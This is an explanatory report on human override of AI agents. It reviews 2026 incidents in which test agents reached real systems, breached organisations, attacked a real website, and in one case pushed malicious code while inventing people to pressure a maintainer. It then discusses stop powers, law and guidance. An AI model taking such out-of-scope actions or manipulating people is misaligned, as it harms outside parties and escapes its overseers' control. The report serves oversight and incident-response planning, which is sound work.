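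Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that a misconfigured third-party environment left the models with internet access. The models were also running without their cyber safeguards, as Anthropic intended. Fortune described the incident more dramatically, writing that the models "broke out" of an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

Nobody stopped these agents during the intrusions because nobody knew the intrusions were happening. The earliest dated from April, more than three months before the review. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed. Even a reliable stop button would not have helped here, but a simple check before each run could have. The tester can try to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox and cancel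 the run if the page loads.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly paused its own evaluations. It also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments. Reuters reported on 31 August that outside testing had resumed under new safeguards. Most of the training had also resumed, but according to OODA Loop, some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review or better monitoring.

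In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic blamed "a failure of operational security" and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic has since added tests for it, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

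A similar mistake occurred during evaluations of OpenAI's models at Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected. A fictional target's name happened to match a real web address, and a model attacked the real site, apparently believing it was part of the exercise. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July and paused the evaluations.

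A better-behaved model might not have avoided this. The model had permission to attack a target with that name, and its operator had assured it that it could not reach anything real. Only the people running the test could have known otherwise.

### The UK institute's open internet access

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts to break into simulated networks and find a protected piece of data. The agents worked in virtual machines, and none of them tried to break out of these machines.

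The agents could already reach the outside world. In ten of the runs, AISI counted 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

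On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the proposed code and declared a security incident. AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, every run had ended and the relevant machines were isolated.

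That was much faster than OpenAI's response to either of its alerts. The evidence was easier to interpret, since a message to a stranger on a public website is plainly outside a simulated network. AISI also stopped everything related before sorting out the details.

Detection was much slower. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, up to three days before the alert. AISI acknowledges that it relied on general security monitoring, which detected the traffic after the fact, and had no real-time monitoring of the evaluation. If the harmful activity lasted 72 hours before the alert and one hour after it, halving the detection time would have ended it 36 hours sooner, compared with 30 minutes for halving the response time.

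The agents' work remained on other people's systems after the agents were stopped. AISI had to ask GitHub, which hosts the software project, to help remove it and notify the users the agents had contacted. One agent had posted public notes that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

The prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but it didn't explain how agents could use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the rules. These flaws can't fully explain why agents went out of bounds, because some did so even when they had everything they needed.

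AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access for each test. It is also building finer controls for its simulated networks and live monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope.

### Failed isolation, mistakes and deliberate access

News reports often describe all of these cases as escapes, but the boundary failed in different ways.

| Case | What the operator believed | How agents reached outside systems | First effective signal | Response |
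|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | No internet access | They broke through a shared service | Security alert on 19 July | Stops began after 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI, September | No internet access | One found a gap in the restrictions | Alert from a monitoring model | Manual stop about 2.5 hours after a person acknowledged the alert |
| Anthropic, from April | No internet access | The test environment was online by mistake | Review of old transcripts in July | Too late to stop the intrusions |
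| Irregular, July | No internet access | The test environment was online by mistake | Irregular's own discovery | Irregular paused the evaluations |
| AISI, July | Agents would attack only simulated targets | AISI gave them access on purpose | Unusual outgoing data on 28 July | All runs ended within an hour |

In July the agents had to defeat working security controls, so the remedy is stronger isolation with more than one layer. For Anthropic and Irregular, testing the connection before each run would have taken far less work and probably been enough. OpenAI's September case falls between these, because the gap was a configuration error but the agent had to search for it. AISI's sandbox worked as designed, and a stronger one with the same open connection would have made no difference, so AISI needed limits on what agents could do online.

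The equivalents for the invoice firm are an agent that breaks out of its virtual machine, an administrator who forgets to turn on the proxy's allowlist, and a login that lets the agent approve payments. The last two are much more likely in an ordinary office, and the firm can check for both in a few minutes before the monthly run.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs amount to about one in 47,000, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run out of 12. These rates can't be used to compare how dangerous the agents were, because all of AISI's runs had a route to the internet by design, while most of Anthropic's may have had none. AISI's runs also weren't independent, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

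The conditions were also unusual. The cyber evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all ran with some safeguards disabled, and the model mainly responsible at OpenAI was a research model the company never intended to release. AISI isn't sure when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An office agent with its normal protections would probably misbehave less often. The September run is harder to attribute to unusual conditions, because it began with an ordinary search task and the agent's training already discouraged what it did.

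The published cases understate the problem. Anthropic found its incidents only because a competitor's disclosure led it to search its records, and a company that doesn't search will have nothing to disclose. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, based on a broader review of its models' activity. The detailed accounts cover only a handful of victims.

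## Who holds the override, and what laws and official guidance require

OpenAI's September 2026 run continued for hours after an alert, apparently because nobody was sure who should stop it. In May, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had advised organisations to decide, before deploying an agent, who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The power to stop an agent is usually split among several people or companies, because each can stop only the part it controls.

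### Who can stop what

| Who | What they can stop | What they can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| User (the bookkeeper) | Her own session | Other sessions on the same job |
| Operator (the firm's IT department) | Every guest, login and gateway it runs | Payments already at the bank, and agents in other firms |
| Model provider | Its model service, for one customer or for all | Scripts already running in the guest, and copies of the model on other people's machines |
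| Owner of an outside system (the accounting site or the bank) | The agent's access to that system | The agent's work anywhere else |

Firms easily forget the last row. The accounting site can refuse a payment whatever the agent or its operator does, but only if somebody there knows there is a problem. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. Until then, the people best placed to shut OpenAI's agent out of the Australian system had no warning from the company.

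The second row is less clear-cut when the agent is built into a vendor's software. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT gets to stop the agent. If the invoice agent came as a feature of the accounting website, the website company would run the guest, and the firm might have only an "off" setting and have to depend on its contract. Participants in a May workshop held by the US standards agency NIST wanted stronger contract terms on vendors' responsibilities and on notifying customers of incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. For the invoice firm, useful terms would include a phone line staffed at night, a time limit for stopping the agent and a ban on restarting it without the firm's consent.

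Login keys have the same problem. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, an identity-security company, about a leak at the coding service OpenCode. The leak exposed keys that customers had stored there for other companies' AI services, and some customers reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. OpenCode couldn't cancel the keys. Only the company that issued a key could, usually at the request of an account holder who might not know about the leak.

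### Models that anyone can download

A company that keeps its model's weights private can end all authorised use by switching off its own servers. It gives up that power when it publishes the weights, because anyone can then download the file and run the model. The company can remove the file from its website, but it can't delete the copies and modified versions people have made. If the invoice firm runs a downloaded model on its own server, the firm's IT department can stop that copy, but the company that trained the model can't.

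Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal off switch is nearly impossible today, and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. He advises firms to control their own agents and keep other people's agents out. This is sound advice for a firm, but it leaves nobody responsible for an agent whose owner has lost track of it or wants it to do harm. To stop such an agent, somebody would have to find the machine it runs on and persuade or compel the machine's owner, or the cloud company that rents it out, to act.

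Keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee a complete stop either, as the checkpoint OpenAI overlooked in July showed. An agent might also copy the weights to a machine the company doesn't control. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) therefore says developers should give particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy weights or run a model unmonitored. NSA is the US National Security Agency, and CISA is the country's civilian cybersecurity agency.

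### Binding duties in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour;
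- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last requirement is stricter than it looks, since a half-finished batch of payments isn't a safe state. Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior clerk who needs a manager's permission to press the button would probably lack that authority.

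The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first is systems with listed uses in areas such as employment, education, credit, public benefits, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, with exceptions for some minor tasks. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as the safety parts of lifts. An agent that matches suppliers' invoices probably belongs to neither group, but it would probably be high-risk if the firm also had it rank job applicants.

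These duties don't apply yet. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until then, Article 14 is a useful specification for anyone buying an agent, but buyers can't assume the vendor has met it.

Under Article 14, a deployer also may not act on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. There are exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The Act doesn't require a second person's approval to stop a system. This difference makes sense because acting on a false match can badly harm someone, while a needless stop usually just causes a delay.

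### Proposals in the United States

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) is a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The draft text from Lieu's office would direct the Department of Homeland Security to issue rules within 90 days of enactment. Those rules would require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model's inference, cut off users' access to it, and suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use.

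The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* describes the triggers, which include a loss of control and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records and, where practicable, notify affected users, according to the bill tracker PRIA.

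The bill would cover few companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would apply only if training the system cost more than $100 million in computing and the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A $20 million fine equals about two weeks' income from the system for a company at the revenue threshold, but only three and a half hours' income for one that earns $50 billion a year from it, so the fine would be weakest against the largest companies.

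The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but OpenAI's agents were running an internal test with an unreleased model. The process would also be slow, since a company would have 15 days to report an incident. A company that wants to stop its model will have done so long before an order arrives, so the power to issue one would matter mainly against a company that refuses.

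On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January.

IT Brew reports that a Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button" for shutting down AI systems. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order asking experts for recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and on independent checks that the shutoffs work, according to an opinion article in Gulf News. The order is in force, but its request for recommendations doesn't oblige any company to build a shutoff.

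A second House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could also limit what California does next. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including third-party audits. On 19 November, one of its sponsors proposed keeping state laws that give people stronger protections, but Broadband Breakfast had seen no bill text with that change.

### What the security agencies advise

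None of the official guidance below is binding. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* for organisations that build, sell or run agents, and NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April. The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August in response to that summer's incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace this advice.

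The NIST, NSA and CISA guide came out on 16 October. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that the guide's title refers to "super intelligence" because that is the Trump administration's name for AI. The agencies wrote the guide's ten practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but note that they may also suit firms that deploy such agents. The summaries in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* and a Russian-language article by Inc. Russia describe the later practices.

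| | Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners, April | NCSC, August | NIST, NSA and CISA, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Keep high-risk agents in separate domains, with no write access to logs | Use robust sandboxes for riskier work; refuse network connections by default; separate the agent from the model service | Use single-use infrastructure where possible; send necessary traffic through a monitored gateway |
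| Monitoring | Watch internal processes as well as inputs and outputs; use several independent monitors | Monitor riskier activity in real time and name who is responsible | Test the monitors by attacking them; plant markers that reveal an agent out of bounds |
| Shutdown | Allow people to interrupt a task; make agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person | Be able to halt agents at once, cutting network access and links to the model if necessary | Write a shutdown policy that also covers failed or altered monitors; automate its enforcement |
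| Recovery | Keep earlier versions to return to; rehearse containment and recovery | Include agents in the organisation's incident response | Rebuild compromised environments; check every containment layer before a restart; record the risk accepted |

The April guidance is the most cautious about what agents should do, advising organisations to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In one of its warning examples, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems and email. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then approves payments under the agent's identity, and the logs look legitimate. A firm that follows this advice could let its agent draft payments but would find it hard to justify letting the agent release them.

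The same paper says system designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. It also suggests requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and from a person as well for high-stakes actions. Approval by several agents is weak protection for the invoice firm, because one doctored invoice could fool every agent that reads it.

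The October guide is more useful on restarts. It recommends that senior leaders be satisfied with the level of risk before anyone resumes a training run, evaluation or deployment. Such a review would have been useful for OpenAI's restart on 7 July, because the agents were back online within a day.

The guide also defines a "control incident" awkwardly, as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. The agencies count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed. If the invoice agent raises its own spending limit to finish the job, that could be a control incident, but if it does so while following instructions in an attacker's invoice, the agencies wouldn't treat its action as the primary cause of one. The distinction helps investigators, but staff can't usually make it while payments are going out, so the firm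 should use the same stop for both.

The TechRadar article objects that the agencies wrote for AI laboratories and left out the outside organisations that agents had harmed. It also objects that their list of what to monitor omits the logins and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. The point about access is valid for the invoice firm, whose most reliable record of the agent's actions is the accounting site's own log.

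### The case against a powerful override

A person who can stop every agent in an organisation can do serious damage, even with good intentions. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident reaches may suspend far more than it needs to. Suppose a model provider cuts off all 10,000 of its business customers for an hour because one firm's agent is paying doctored invoices. If the interruption costs each customer $20 in staff time, the provider has caused $200,000 in losses to prevent a loss of a few thousand. Some customers may also depend on the model for more urgent work, such as sorting emergency calls.

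Insiders can abuse the override too. A dishonest employee at the invoice firm could pause the agent an hour before a payment deadline, then offer to process the "urgent" payments by hand, with fewer checks. A thief with an administrator's login could freeze the whole business and demand money. If the same login can delete guests, the thief can also destroy the evidence.

A government's power to order a shutdown raises further concerns. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that officials are far more likely to misuse H.R. 9917 than to solve a break-in with it. He also expects companies to meet only the government's minimum, which he calls "a sort of false baseline of safety".

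The draft could be misused. It would require companies to be able to suspend users whom the Secretary identifies as likely to break the law or just the model's terms of service. An order would still need a covered incident first, but a later Congress could loosen that condition once the system was in place. The officials whom the Secretary must consult belong to the same administration. A better law would set an expiry date for each order and let a court review it quickly.

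Thierer's argument about minimum standards is less convincing, because it applies to almost any safety rule, and a company that can't stop its own model hasn't met even a low standard. The draft on Lieu's site is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so work on the bill had begun before the public knew about it. That counts against the concern, which Reason also reports, that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

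### Safeguards and the delay they add

Most safeguards against abuse slow people down, but an override is useful only if it is quick. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of Nextron Systems points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. At the earlier rate of one $450 payment every 50 seconds, 72 payments totaling $32,400 would go through in that hour.

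The firm can avoid much of this conflict by setting different rules for a pause and for the steps that follow it. Suppose two managers are each reachable 90% of the time, independently. The firm can act 99% of the time if either can act alone, but only 81% of the time if both must agree. Letting either manager act alone suits a pause, which the firm can easily reverse, and requiring both to agree suits a restart, which can usually wait. The delays below are rough estimates for a firm of this size.

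| Safeguard | What it protects against | Delay to a pause | Delay to a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate duties | One person stopping the agent, erasing the evidence and restarting it | None | Minutes to hours, while somebody else reviews the case |
| Two-person approval | A mistake, a dishonest insider or one stolen login | About ten minutes, or 12 more payments, so the firm shouldn't require it | Overnight, if one of the two has gone home |
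| Tamper-resistant log | Somebody hiding who gave an order | Under a second | None, unless the log is down |
| Appeal | A mistaken stop that nobody reviews | None, because it comes afterwards | Up to a fixed deadline, such as four working hours |
| Emergency delegation | A decision-maker who doesn't answer | Two minutes before the deputy takes over | None, if a deputy can't approve a restart |

A log is tamper-resistant if those whose actions it records can't change it, so the firm should keep it where neither the agent nor the IT staff on duty can edit it. A pause should still work if the log fails, because otherwise an attacker could prevent pauses by disabling the log. However, the agent shouldn't restart until the log is working again.

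An appeal is for people harmed by a stop, such as a supplier waiting for money or a customer whose account the provider suspended by mistake. It should go to somebody who didn't order the stop. The firm can also reduce the harm by keeping another way to do the work. For example, the bookkeeper can pay an urgent supplier by hand, as long as she follows the usual checks.

Emergency delegation is easy to abuse if it never ends. The deputy's authority should cover pauses and login suspensions and expire at the end of the shift, and the log should record each use.

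### Assigning the powers in the invoice firm

A small firm could divide the powers like this:

| Power | Who may use it alone | Who must agree together | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the run | Bookkeeper, IT person on duty or automated monitor | – | Covers every guest on the job, and lasts until an approved restart |
| Block the model for this job | IT person on duty | – | Other jobs keep their access |
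| Revoke the agent's login | Accounting-site administrator or deputy | – | The separate account that cancels payments keeps working |
| Delete a guest or its logs | Nobody | Head of IT and finance manager | An investigator has a copy |
| Restart the run | Nobody | Head of IT and finance manager | They know the cause, have checked the controls and have accounted for every payment |
| Change who holds these powers | Nobody | Finance manager and a director | The log records the change |

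The bookkeeper is allowed to pause the agent because she is the most likely to notice a wrong supplier, and a needless pause costs the firm perhaps $20. She isn't allowed to revoke the login, since that could lock out other staff who share it or prevent payments from being cancelled. She should have the administrator's phone number, and the administrator should be able to act on her call without anyone's permission.

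The head of IT and the finance manager both have to agree before the agent restarts, because the head of IT can tell whether the proxy and the stop command work, while the finance manager can tell which payments were genuine and whether the firm can bear the remaining risk. If they disagree, the agent stays off and the bookkeeper processes the urgent invoices herself.

The model provider and the accounting site could each cut the agent off in the middle of a batch, whatever the firm decides, so the firm should ask both how they would announce a stop and whether they would restore access automatically. If access comes back at night without warning, the harness could resume the job that the provider had interrupted. The firm can prevent this by having the harness treat any loss of access to the model as a pause that needs the usual two approvals to lift.

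A freelancer who is both user and operator can at least wait until the next morning before restarting the agent after a problem. If her bank allows it, she can also ask her accountant to approve payments to new account numbers, so that a second person checks the action she is least able to reverse.
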